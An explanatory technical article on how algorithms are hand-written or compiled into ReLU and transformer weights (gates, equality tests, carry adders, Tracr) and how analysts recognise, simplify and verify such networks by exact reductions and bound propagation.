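# Recovering hard-coded algorithms from neural network weights by logic and constraint methods

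## Networks whose weights were written, and what it means to recover the algorithm

A neural network is a long list of numbers and a fixed rule for combining them with an input. Someone with the whole list can run the network on any input and inspect every intermediate value, but may still have no idea what the network computes. The trading firm Jane Street set this problem as a public puzzle, with a network that outputs 0 for almost every input. An analyst could try a thousand words, get 0 each time, and know little more than at the start.

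Most neural networks are trained. An optimiser adjusts their weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of data, and nobody writes down an algorithm. For some networks, though, a person, a compiler or a language model chose the weights so that the network would carry out a particular computation, such as adding numbers, validating a card number or computing a hash. Recovering the algorithm of such a network means working back from the weights to a description of the computation that a person can read and check.

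### Layers, weights, biases and ReLU

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. If the result is negative, the unit replaces it with zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network made of such layers is a ReLU network. Its final layer usually omits the ReLU so that the output can be any number.

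The lecture slides by Kang, *L2 deep feedforward networks*, contain an example small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. Two units read them, and an output unit reads those two:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights into the first layer are 1, the biases there are 0 and −1, and the output unit has weights 1 and −2 and bias 0. There are only four possible inputs:

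| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the network computes exclusive or (XOR). The ReLU has an effect in the top row, where it changes the sum for h₂ from −1 to 0. Without the ReLU, the output for (0, 0) would be 2.

Without a ReLU, no choice of weights could compute XOR. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the layers would collapse into a single formula ax₁ + bx₂ + c. For any such formula, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for XOR the totals are 0 and 2. A ReLU network can compute functions that no such formula can because its units switch between zero and a positive value. This switching also makes a large network hard to analyse, since each unit that can switch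 doubles the number of cases an analyst might have to consider.

### Hard-coded networks

The XOR network is hard-coded, meaning that a person or program wrote its weights to carry out a chosen algorithm. In a learned network, an optimiser finds the weights from data or reward.

In some hard-coded networks, people set the weights themselves, as Jane Street's designer did. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) traces the practice back to Towell and Shavlik's KBANN of 1994, which turned a set of logical rules into the layout and starting weights of a network. KBANN is a borderline case of a hard-coded network because its designers then trained it.

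Other hard-coded networks come from compilers, programs that translate source code into weights by fixed rules. The best known is *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which turns a program written in RASP into a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that runs it. RASP is a small language for describing what transformers can compute. More recent compilers start from other languages. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) introduces a language called Cajal, with a proof that its programs compile correctly, and Sheneman's *The Neural Compiler* (2026) turns symbolic programs into frozen modules for scientific models.

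Language models have recently begun to write network weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for this practice, in which a general-purpose language model reads and writes weights directly, using a description of the task instead of an optimiser. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), people had until then compiled programs into weights only mechanically or by hand. The same month, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) described networks written this way steering a real tractor.

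A language model that produces network weights can resemble a compiler, since it often writes a short Python program that fills them in. But a compiler translates a formal program by rules that can be checked once and for all, whereas a language model also has to work out the method and, as Lehmann points out, gives no guarantee of correctness. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model-written network that was supposed to return the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by one day. An analyst who concluded that this network computes the day of the week would have recovered the intended function rather than the one the weights compute.

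Hard-coded networks are useful to researchers because an interpretation of one can be checked against the algorithm written into its weights. When nobody knows which program a learned network runs, researchers can't tell whether an interpretation of it succeeded. Lindner and colleagues built their compiler largely to get around this problem, by producing networks whose structure is known in advance.

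### Five things "recovering the algorithm" can mean

Recovering a network's algorithm can mean any of five things, and methods that achieve one are often poor at another.

They may have identified the network, meaning they found out which function it computes. "It is XOR" identifies the small network above. Only the function matters for identification, and very different weights can compute the same one. For example, multiplying every first-layer weight and bias by ten and dividing the output weights by ten changes the weights but not the outputs.

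Researchers may have found out which units carry out which step, which is location. In the XOR network, h₁ counts the ones and h₂ detects when both inputs are 1. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they split an explanation into the "what" and the "where". They trained a tiny network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units, and enumerated all its possible explanations. Several parts of the network each reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone, and the units in a single part could be interpreted in several consistent ways. So a correct account of location need not be the only correct one, even when the function is certain.

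Inversion means finding an input that makes the network give a chosen output. This is trivial for XOR, where the input (0, 1) gives 1, but not in general. One-way functions, for example, are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert.

Prediction means knowing what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Some of these are ordinary inputs, but others lie outside the range the author had in mind, where the function's name can mislead. Given the pair (3, 0), for example, the XOR network returns 3 − 2·2 = −1, which nobody would expect from the definition of XOR. Someone who understands the mechanism well can also predict cases like this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked out that a network written to measure shortest paths would be right for distances up to 4,096 and would return 4,096 for anything longer. On a chain of links of length 5, it should therefore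 first go wrong at the 820th link, where the true distance is 4,100. They recorded this prediction before running the network, and it was correct.

Finally, a proof establishes that a proposed program gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. A certificate is a proof of this kind that someone else can check. The four rows of the table above are a certificate for XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. They don't cover the input (3, 0), so the claim has to state its domain.

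### Two locks

A password check shows how far apart these five can lie. Take a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single unit with weights 1, −1, 1, 1 and bias −2, followed by a ReLU. It outputs 1 for the password 1011 and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Here everything arrives at once. The signs of the weights spell out the password, so whoever identifies the function has inverted it too. There is only one unit in which to locate anything, and sixteen trials complete the proof. (The input 3, 0, 0, 0 also opens this lock. The proof covers zeros and ones only.)

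A network can check a password without storing it, as careful websites do. Its biases hold the password's hash, a number that a one-way function computes from the text. The network hashes whatever the user types and outputs 1 if the result matches the stored hash.

An analyst might identify this function completely, name the hash, point to the units that perform each step, and even prove the description correct, without learning the password. The analyst would still have to guess it, and whether guessing works depends on how predictable a password the person chose, not on the network. The solver whose work Jane Street recounts got to roughly this point, though without a proof. He knew which hash function the network seemed to compute and which value it tested for, but he still lacked an input that produced that value.

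An analyst can also achieve inversion without recovering the algorithm. If a colleague gives the analyst the password, the inversion is done, but the analyst has learned nothing about the hash or whether the designer added a second password for private use.

A program can predict a network's outputs almost perfectly without identifying the algorithm in its weights. If the password consists of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and the one-line program "always output 0" agrees with the network on all of them except the password itself. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of exposing the error.

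Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that a cleverer choice of tests often does no better. They consider circuits with two or more layers of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. For any such circuit and any t of its input bits, a rival can be built by adding one gate that recognises a particular pattern of those bits and overrides the output when the pattern occurs. There are 2ᵗ patterns and hence 2ᵗ rivals, each of which differs from the original only on inputs with its own pattern. Each test input has exactly one pattern, so it can rule out at most one rival. Ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ tests, which is more than a trillion for t = 40.

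The theorem applies to an analyst who sees only a network's inputs and outputs. Much of the case for working from weights is that they contain any extra gate, so an analyst who has them could find it.

### Constraint solvers and circuit tracing

A constraint solver is a program that takes a set of unknowns and a set of conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. In a sudoku, for example, the empty cells are the unknowns and the rules are the conditions. A solver typically tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A neural network can be written as a constraint problem because each unit's arithmetic is a condition that ties its value to the values before it. If we add the condition that the output be 1, any solution includes an input that produces that output. We can also have the solver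 search for an input on which the network and a proposed program disagree. If it proves that there is none, the two are equivalent. Three kinds of constraint problem are SAT, which uses true/false variables; SMT, which combines logic with arithmetic; and integer programming, which uses linear inequalities over whole-number variables. Solving any of them can take impractically long.

Circuit tracing is closer to how a biologist studies an organism. The analyst follows values through the network's units, guesses what some of the units do, and then changes their values to see what depends on them. A circuit here is a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs and accounts for some piece of behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation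 to its behaviour. Most people who use the method work on learned networks.

Tracing the XOR network takes a minute. The unit h₂ is positive only for the input (1, 1), which suggests that it handles that case. Setting h₂ to zero and rerunning all four possible inputs gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last output has changed, which is consistent with the guess. Trying every input is usually impractical in a large network, and Méloux and colleagues note that researchers estimate the agreement between their explanation and the network from a random sample of inputs.

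## How exact arithmetic is written into weights, and the traces it leaves

The XOR network needed only two hidden units. Designers build larger computations by joining small parts like it, much as chip designers join logic gates. Each part leaves a characteristic pattern in the weights, so an analyst who knows how the parts work has a fair chance of recognising them in somebody else's network.

### Gates and wires

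Take two bits, a and b, each 0 or 1. The second hidden unit of the XOR network, ReLU(a + b − 1), is 1 only when both bits are 1, so by itself it computes the logical operation AND. The other basic operations are just as short:

- NOT a = ReLU(1 − a)
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

For OR, the sum a + b is correct except when both bits are 1, where it is 2 instead of 1, so the formula subtracts the AND term. The XOR formula, which is the earlier network written on one line, subtracts it twice. Both formulas end in a weighted sum, which can be folded into the next layer's weights. A later unit that needs a XOR b can take a and b as inputs with weight 1 each and the AND unit's output with weight −2.

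Other designers write the same gates differently. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) compiles descriptions of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write a tape, into networks. Its OR is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)), which first computes "neither" and then negates it. Its XOR takes three layers and computes the AND of "not both" and "at least one". An analyst who searched only for the weights 1 and −2 would miss this XOR.

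Gates with more than two inputs can be computed from s, the number of inputs that are 1. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves formulas for any number of inputs. OR is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which rises to 1 at s = 1 and stays there. XOR of three bits is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2), which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) gives 0, 0, 1, 1 over the same range, so it detects whether at least two of three bits are 1. One column of a binary addition needs only these last two formulas, the first for the sum bit and the second for the carry.

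In a plain ReLU network, a value that one layer computes and another needs ten layers later has to pass through every layer in between. It can be carried by a wire, which is a unit with one incoming weight of 1, no other inputs and a bias of 0. Since ReLU(x) = x whenever x is 0 or more, the wire leaves such values unchanged. For a value that can be negative, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into weights, uses two units and the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

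A wire with a switch, which passes x or outputs 0 depending on a bit p, needs one large weight. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1,000. Then ReLU(x − 1000·(1 − p)) equals x when p is 1, and 0 when p is 0, because subtracting 1,000 brings any allowed x to zero or below. Any weight at least as large as the largest x would also work.

### Testing whether two numbers are equal

A program that checks a password or a hash has to test whether a computed number v equals a stored number x. The test should output 1 when v = x and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can't do this for all real numbers, because its output changes continuously with its input and the test has to jump at x. But if v and x are whole numbers, the test only has to be right at whole numbers, and three ReLUs are enough.

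The term ReLU(v − x + 1) starts to rise at v = x − 1 and reaches 1 at v = x. To bring the total back down, the designer subtracts 2·ReLU(v − x), which turns the upward slope of 1 into a downward slope of 1, so the total returns to 0 at v = x + 1. Adding ReLU(v − x − 1) then levels it off at 0. The complete test is

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| v − x | ReLU(v − x − 1) | −2·ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | Total |
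|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −6 | 4 | 0 |

When v is below the target x, every term is 0. When v exceeds x by a positive whole number n, the terms are n − 1, −2n and n + 1, which sum to 0. The Jane Street puzzle ends in sixteen of these tests side by side. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), one solver's write-up, confirmed by trial that the formula picks out the right value for every target from 1 to 254.

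The test can give answers between 0 and 1 when the input is not a whole number. At v = x + 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1 and 1.5, which add up to 0.5. The graph is a triangle that peaks at x and falls to 0 at x − 1 and x + 1. Yang and colleagues give a version that falls to 0 at any chosen distance ε from x, but it needs output weights of size 1/ε. Inputs closer to x than ε, other than x itself, still give answers between 0 and 1.

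A designer can guarantee that no such value arises by using whole numbers for all the inputs, weights and biases. Every unit in the first layer then adds and multiplies only whole numbers, and a ReLU turns a whole number into a whole number, so the second layer also receives whole numbers, and so on to the last layer. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) uses this induction in one of its proofs. Once the weights and biases are whole numbers, whole-number inputs are enough to keep the entire network exact.

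That condition can fail if somebody else chooses the inputs. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, studied networks that carry out encryption and receive arbitrary real numbers where the designer expected bits. They found that the natural ReLU versions of standard ciphers are correct on bits but insecure against such inputs, and they gave a construction with little overhead that is provably secure in exact arithmetic. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, then showed that this guarantee doesn't carry over to the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

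### A network that tests whether two numbers add up to 5

These parts are enough to build a small, complete program that takes two numbers from 0 to 3, adds them, and outputs 1 only when the sum is 5. Each number is encoded as two bits, with a = 2a₁ + a₀ and b = 2b₁ + b₀. The network adds them as people do on paper, starting with the right-hand column and carrying into the next.

| Layer | Unit | What it holds |
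|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = ReLU(a₀ + b₀) | ones in the right column |
| 1 | c = ReLU(a₀ + b₀ − 1) | carry into the left column |
| 1 | m = ReLU(a₁ + b₁) | ones in the left column |
| 2 | s₀ = ReLU(k − 2c) | right digit of the sum |
| 2 | u₁ = ReLU(m + c) | left column with the carry |
| 2 | u₂ = ReLU(m + c − 1) | the same, less 1 |
| 2 | u₃ = ReLU(m + c − 2) | the same, less 2 |
| 3 | w = ReLU(s₀) | a wire for the right digit |
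| 3 | s₁ = ReLU(u₁ − 2u₂ + 2u₃) | middle digit of the sum |
| 3 | s₂ = ReLU(u₂ − u₃) | left digit of the sum |
| 4 | e₁ = ReLU(4s₂ + 2s₁ + w − 6) | equality test, part 1 |
| 4 | e₂ = ReLU(4s₂ + 2s₁ + w − 5) | equality test, part 2 |
| 4 | e₃ = ReLU(4s₂ + 2s₁ + w − 4) | equality test, part 3 |
| Output | y = e₁ − 2e₂ + e₃ | 1 if the sum is 5 |

The right column is an XOR with its AND kept as the carry. The left column has three bits to add, a₁, b₁ and c, so it uses the three-bit formulas. Layer 4 turns the digits back into a number and compares it with 5. Four additions show the network at work:

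| a + b | k, c, m | s₀ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | s₂ s₁ w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 011 (3) | 0 |
| 1 + 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 100 (4) | 0 |
| 2 + 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 101 (5) | 1 |
| 3 + 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 110 (6) | 0 |

Of the sixteen possible inputs, only 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 give an output of 1. The unit e₁ never rises above 0, because no sum exceeds 6. It is there because a designer who reuses a standard equality test copies all three of its parts, including any that aren't needed.

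A network for this task could be much smaller. The weighted sum 2a₁ + a₀ + 2b₁ + b₀ already equals a + b, without any carry. Computing the digits separately makes sense in programs that go on to use them one by one, as hash functions do. A designer could also skip the arithmetic altogether. Yang and colleagues show that a single hidden layer can compute any function of m bits with one unit for each of the 2ᵐ combinations, and here only the two combinations that give 1 need a unit:

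y = ReLU(a₁ − a₀ + b₁ + b₀ − 2) + ReLU(a₁ + a₀ + b₁ − b₀ − 2).

This network gives the same outputs as the fourteen-unit one on all sixteen inputs, but it contains no addition. An analyst who said it adds two numbers would describe its function correctly but not its mechanism.

The two networks give different outputs for inputs outside their intended domain. If a₁ and b₁ are 1 and a₀ and b₀ are both 0.5, the fourteen-unit network in effect adds 2.5 and 2.5, gets 5, and outputs 1, while the lookup version outputs 0.

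### Adding 32-bit numbers

Hash functions such as MD5 work on 32-bit words. An adder for two such words has 64 input bits, so a lookup version with one unit for each input combination would need 2⁶⁴ units. The designer therefore has to compute the sum in steps.

The simplest way is to repeat the left column of the small network 32 times, with each column waiting for the carry from the one before. This is called a ripple-carry adder. Bates builds one from full adders, blocks that add two bits and an incoming carry. Each of his full adders takes eight layers, so a 32-bit addition would take 256 layers, most of which would only wait for the carry.

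A faster adder works out all the carries at the same time. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* illustrates this with the decimal sum 614 + 187. In the right-hand column, 4 + 7 = 11 produces a carry regardless of the other columns. In the middle, 1 + 8 = 9 produces no carry but passes one on if it receives one. On the left, 6 + 1 = 7 does neither. Each of these labels depends only on the column's own digits, so all the columns can be labelled at once. From the labels, we can see that the carry from the right reaches the left-hand column and that the answer is 801.

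In binary, a column generates a carry when both bits are 1, so g = a AND b. It propagates a carry when exactly one bit is 1, so p = a XOR b. A half adder is a circuit that computes both g and p from two bits. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) describes the fast design as half adders at every position, whose outputs show where carries start and where they pass through.

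The next step merges neighbouring columns into blocks. A block generates a carry (G = 1) if a carry comes out of its left end even when none goes in at the right, and it propagates (P = 1) if a carry that goes in at the right comes out at the left. When a left block L joins a right block R, the combined block generates if L does, or if R generates and L propagates. It propagates only if both do. In ReLU form:

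- G = G_L + ReLU(P_L + G_R − 1)
- P = ReLU(P_L + P_R − 1)

The "or" can be replaced with addition because the two cases never occur together. A block propagates a carry only when each of its columns has exactly one 1, and such a block generates no carry of its own.

Every column does this merging at the same time. After the first level, each column has the values for a block of two columns, itself and its right-hand neighbor. Later levels extend the block to 4, 8, 16 and 32 columns. Columns whose blocks already reach the right edge pass their values along on wires. Five levels therefore determine all 32 carries, and engineers call them prefix levels because each column ends up with a summary of everything to its right. For example, in 0111 + 0001 the rightmost column generates and the next two propagate. The first level shows that the two middle columns propagate as a block, and the second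 joins this block to the rightmost column, so the carry reaches the leftmost column after two levels instead of three column-by-column steps. XORing each column's p with its incoming carry then gives the digits of the sum. The designer discards the carry out of the leftmost column, so the result wraps around at 2³², as MD5 requires.

The number of layers depends on how tightly the designer packs the circuit. If each weighted sum feeds straight into the next layer, the adder needs about eight layers, with one for the generate and propagate values, five for the levels and two for the final XOR. With Bates's gates throughout, the half adders, each level and the final XOR would take three layers apiece, for a total of 21. Jane Street has published only that its puzzle contains a parallel carry adder in roughly 20 layers. The adder described here illustrates how such a circuit can work, and the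 real one may be laid out differently.

A lemma in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives a far shallower design, which adds two d-bit numbers with a single hidden layer of 8d units. For each digit of the answer, the network computes the sum s as a single number, using only the digits up to that position, and then uses a few ReLUs to check which range s falls into. For the third digit from the right, for example, s lies between 0 and 14, and the digit is 1 when s is from 4 to 7 or at least 12. This works for any length in exact arithmetic, but it fails on real computers.

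Jane Street published its network in PyTorch, which by default stores numbers as float32, a format with 24 significant binary digits. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but 16,777,217 needs 25 digits and is rounded to 16,777,216. A 32-bit word can be as large as 4,294,967,295, so no single unit in such a network can hold every possible word exactly, and the ranges in the one-layer adder become unreliable for the upper digits. Designers therefore spread a word over several units, as single bits or as bytes. If every intermediate result is a whole number below 2²⁴, float32 arithmetic makes no rounding errors, and proofs about these networks rely on this.

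### Compiling a RASP program into a transformer

A compiler can place gates automatically. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, compiles programs written in the language RASP into transformers, which have two kinds of layer. A feed-forward layer is a small ReLU network that works on each position of the input text separately. An attention layer moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of values from the others. RASP's elementwise operations become feed-forward layers, and its pairs of *select* and *aggregate* operations become attention layers.

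The compiler's standard example computes, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
hit    = (tokens == "x")
before = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(before, hit)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages *hit* over the marked positions and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

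Tracr first draws a graph of which variable depends on which, and works out every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects the dependencies, and assembles the matrices. The blocks pass values through a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each variable has its own place in this list, which is never reused. For the example program the list has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input character, its position and some constants, and the other two hold *hit* and *share*.

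The encoding of the input character has one entry per possible character, with a 1 for the actual character and 0 for the rest. A feed-forward block can then act as a lookup table that maps each possible value to the output the program specifies. For *select*, Tracr writes the comparison into the attention weights, so that a pair of positions scores 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't. Attention layers convert scores into averaging weights through an exponential function, and Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 first, so a position that scored 1 outweighs one that scored 0 by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³. The positions that scored 1 share the weight almost equally, and the others get almost none. The result is extremely close to the average that RASP defines, but it isn't mathematically exact, unlike the output of the ReLU gates above.

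Attention can only average, so Tracr counts indirectly. To count the w positions that a *select* marks, it adds a special marker at the start of the text and averages a variable that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The average is 1/(1 + w), which a feed-forward layer converts to w.

The example program needs one feed-forward layer and one attention layer, in that order. Transformers alternate the two types, starting with attention, so the compiled network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

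### What the constructions leave in the weights

Idle layers are one of several signs that somebody wrote a network's weights, and most of the others follow directly from how the parts work.

The weights and biases are small whole numbers because gates count ones and compare the count with a threshold. Every non-zero weight in the sum-to-5 network is −2, −1, 1, 2 or 4. The solver in Jane Street's account concluded from the whole-number weights alone that nobody had trained the puzzle network.

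A gate reads only two or three values, however many the layer holds, so all its other weights are 0. In the sum-to-5 network, which is very narrow, 16 of the 48 weights are 0 for this reason. In wider networks, most weights are 0. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs the XOR of two B-bit words with 8B non-zero parameters. For 32-bit words, that is 256 non-zero parameters in layers with room for 6,144 weights.

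**Layers that mostly copy.** While a few gates compute new values, wires copy all the others forward. In a table of a layer's weights, the wires appear as a diagonal line of ones surrounded by zeros, as in an identity matrix. Bates builds each layer by starting from an identity matrix and changing only the rows for the gate. If the layer holds 59 values, as in his example of a machine that checks brackets, the first layer of a half adder changes two rows, leaves 57 as copies, and has 61 non-zero weights out of 3,481. In about 1,500 layers of the Jane Street puzzle, 80 per cent of the units only copied a value.

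**Repeated blocks.** A designer who needs an adder forty times writes it once and reuses it, and algorithms such as hash functions repeat the same steps many times. The puzzle's layer widths go through the same 48-layer cycle 32 times.

Networks written by language models show some of the same signs. These models have become dependable at exact constructions. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 85 construction problems in which correctness depends only on the weights. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute examined a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights, about 4 per cent, were non-zero, and it used only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Its non-zero weights had a median size of 10 and a maximum of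 1,000. In a network trained on the game by an optimiser, nearly all the weights were non-zero, their median size was 0.08, and none reached 9.

The large weights into the second layer, which were in the hundreds, make its units act as on/off switches, like the switched wire described earlier. A Breakout network written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly sparse, with 6 per cent of its weights set and a median of 30, but its largest weight was only 108. Sparsity was therefore a more consistent sign of a written network than large weights, although two written networks and one trained network are too few to establish what is typical. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports the same contrast, describing the weights of compiled networks as very sparse and those of trained networks as dense and unstructured.

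None of these signs is conclusive. Many trained networks also have whole-number weights because engineers quantise them to save memory, rounding each weight to one of, say, 256 levels and storing the level's number. A quantised network usually uses most of the levels, while a network of gates uses only a handful of values, so counting how often each value occurs is more informative than checking whether the weights are whole. Engineers also prune trained networks by setting small weights to zero, which can make them as sparse as written ones. Exact repetition is harder to explain by training, since an optimiser is unlikely to produce identical weights in two layers unless the designer forced the layers to share them.

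Written weights need not be whole numbers. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Claude computed line detectors from formulas and set other weights to the logarithms of odds, which are rarely whole numbers. But its first attempt left four of the eight filters in the first layer empty, which is another sign of a written network.

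A designer can hide many of these signs. Rescaling the weights as in the XOR example, but by 0.37 instead of ten, removes the whole numbers but leaves the zeros. In a transformer, the designer can remove the zeros too by rotating the residual stream, which, as Lindner and colleagues point out, would mix the separated variables. Researchers have already converted Tracr's networks into ones whose weights resemble trained weights, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such conversions in its experiments.

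## Simplifying a network without changing what it computes

Much of a hard-coded network is unnecessary for computing its output. Some wires only pass values along, copied blocks include parts irrelevant to this particular program, and many ReLUs receive inputs that can never be negative. An analyst can remove all of this before trying to understand the network, provided that every change is an exact reduction, which makes the network smaller and leaves its output the same on every allowed input.

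Engineers who compress networks often accept small changes in what the network computes. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) remove units that are almost always off. This cut the time needed to solve a chemical-plant design problem by 40 to 50 per cent, with answers within 1 per cent of the original. Tolerating rare errors would not work for a network that checks a password, because it outputs 0 for almost every input and a compressor could replace it with the constant 0.

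### Four exact reductions

The analyst wants to remove a unit h, whose inputs are the earlier values g₁, g₂ and so on. A later unit takes the output of h as an input with weight v.

If h is a wire, with a single incoming weight of 1 and a bias of 0, it can be removed as long as its source g is never negative. The later unit then takes g as input directly, with the same weight v. The condition always holds when g is another ReLU unit, since its output is never negative, but it may not hold when g is a raw input to the network.

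The analyst can also remove a unit h if its weighted sum z = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + b is at least 0 on every allowed input. In that case ReLU(z) = z, so the later unit, whose weight on h is v, receives vh = vw₁g₁ + vw₂g₂ + … + vb. The analyst deletes h, adds vw₁ to the later unit's weight on g₁, does the same for the other inputs, and adds vb to its bias. If the inputs, weights and bias of h are all non-negative, z is always at least 0. If any of them can be negative, the analyst must prove this another way.

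Two units with the same inputs, weights and bias always have the same value h. A later unit that reads them with weights v₁ and v₂ receives v₁h + v₂h = (v₁ + v₂)h, so a single unit read with weight v₁ + v₂ can replace both. If the second unit's weights and bias are λ times the first's, for some positive λ, the first unit can replace both with weight v₁ + λv₂, because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z).

Finally, the analyst can delete units that are constant or unused. If a unit's weighted sum never exceeds 0, it always outputs 0. If all its incoming weights are 0, it always outputs ReLU(b), so the analyst first adds v·ReLU(b) to the later unit's bias. If all its outgoing weights are 0, it has no effect on later units.

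One reduction often makes another possible. For example, if v₁ + v₂ is 0, the merged unit is unused and can be removed. The analyst repeats the steps until none applies. The process must end because each step removes a unit.

Removing units usually leaves a graph in which some units take inputs from several layers back. The graph can also have more connections than before, since removing a unit with ten incoming and ten outgoing connections replaces those 20 with as many as 100. Some tools accept only ordinary layers. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) preserves these layers by merging the units in each layer that never clip their input. It replaces them with one new unit for each unit in the next layer, and each new unit holds the replaced units' total contribution to that next-layer unit. If the total can be negative, the method adds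 a constant to it, which the next layer subtracts. In the paper's example, x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the new unit holds x₁ − x₂ + 2 and the next layer subtracts 1.

### The conditions that informal accounts leave out

Jane Street's account of how one solver shrank the puzzle briefly describes three of these steps, without mentioning the bias in any of them. He combined a unit with its source if the unit's only input had a weight of exactly 1. He ignored a ReLU if every incoming weight was positive, and he merged units that had exactly the same inputs.

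The equality test from the previous section, ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1), shows why that matters. Each of its three units has v as its only input, with weight 1, so all three rules seem to apply:

- Treating the units as copies gives v − 2v + v = 0.
- Dropping the ReLUs gives (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1) = 0.
- Merging the units gives a combined weight of 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

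Any of the three would delete the password check and leave a network that always outputs 0. Combining copies is safe because the bias is zero and the source is never negative, not because the network uses whole numbers everywhere, as the post says. The solver's code may well have made all the necessary checks, which a blog post doesn't have to list in full.

### Bound propagation

An analyst can often prove that a ReLU never cuts anything off by working out, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value each unit can take. If a unit reads values gⱼ that lie between lⱼ and uⱼ, with weights wⱼ and bias b, its weighted sum lies between

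L = b + Σ min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ) and U = b + Σ max(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ).

The product of a weight and its input is smallest at the bottom of the input's range if the weight is positive, and at the top if it is negative. Because each term stays within its own range, the sum stays between its lower bound L and upper bound U for every allowed input, and the unit's output after the ReLU stays between max(0, L) and max(0, U). If L ≥ 0, the ReLU never changes the sum, and if U ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0.

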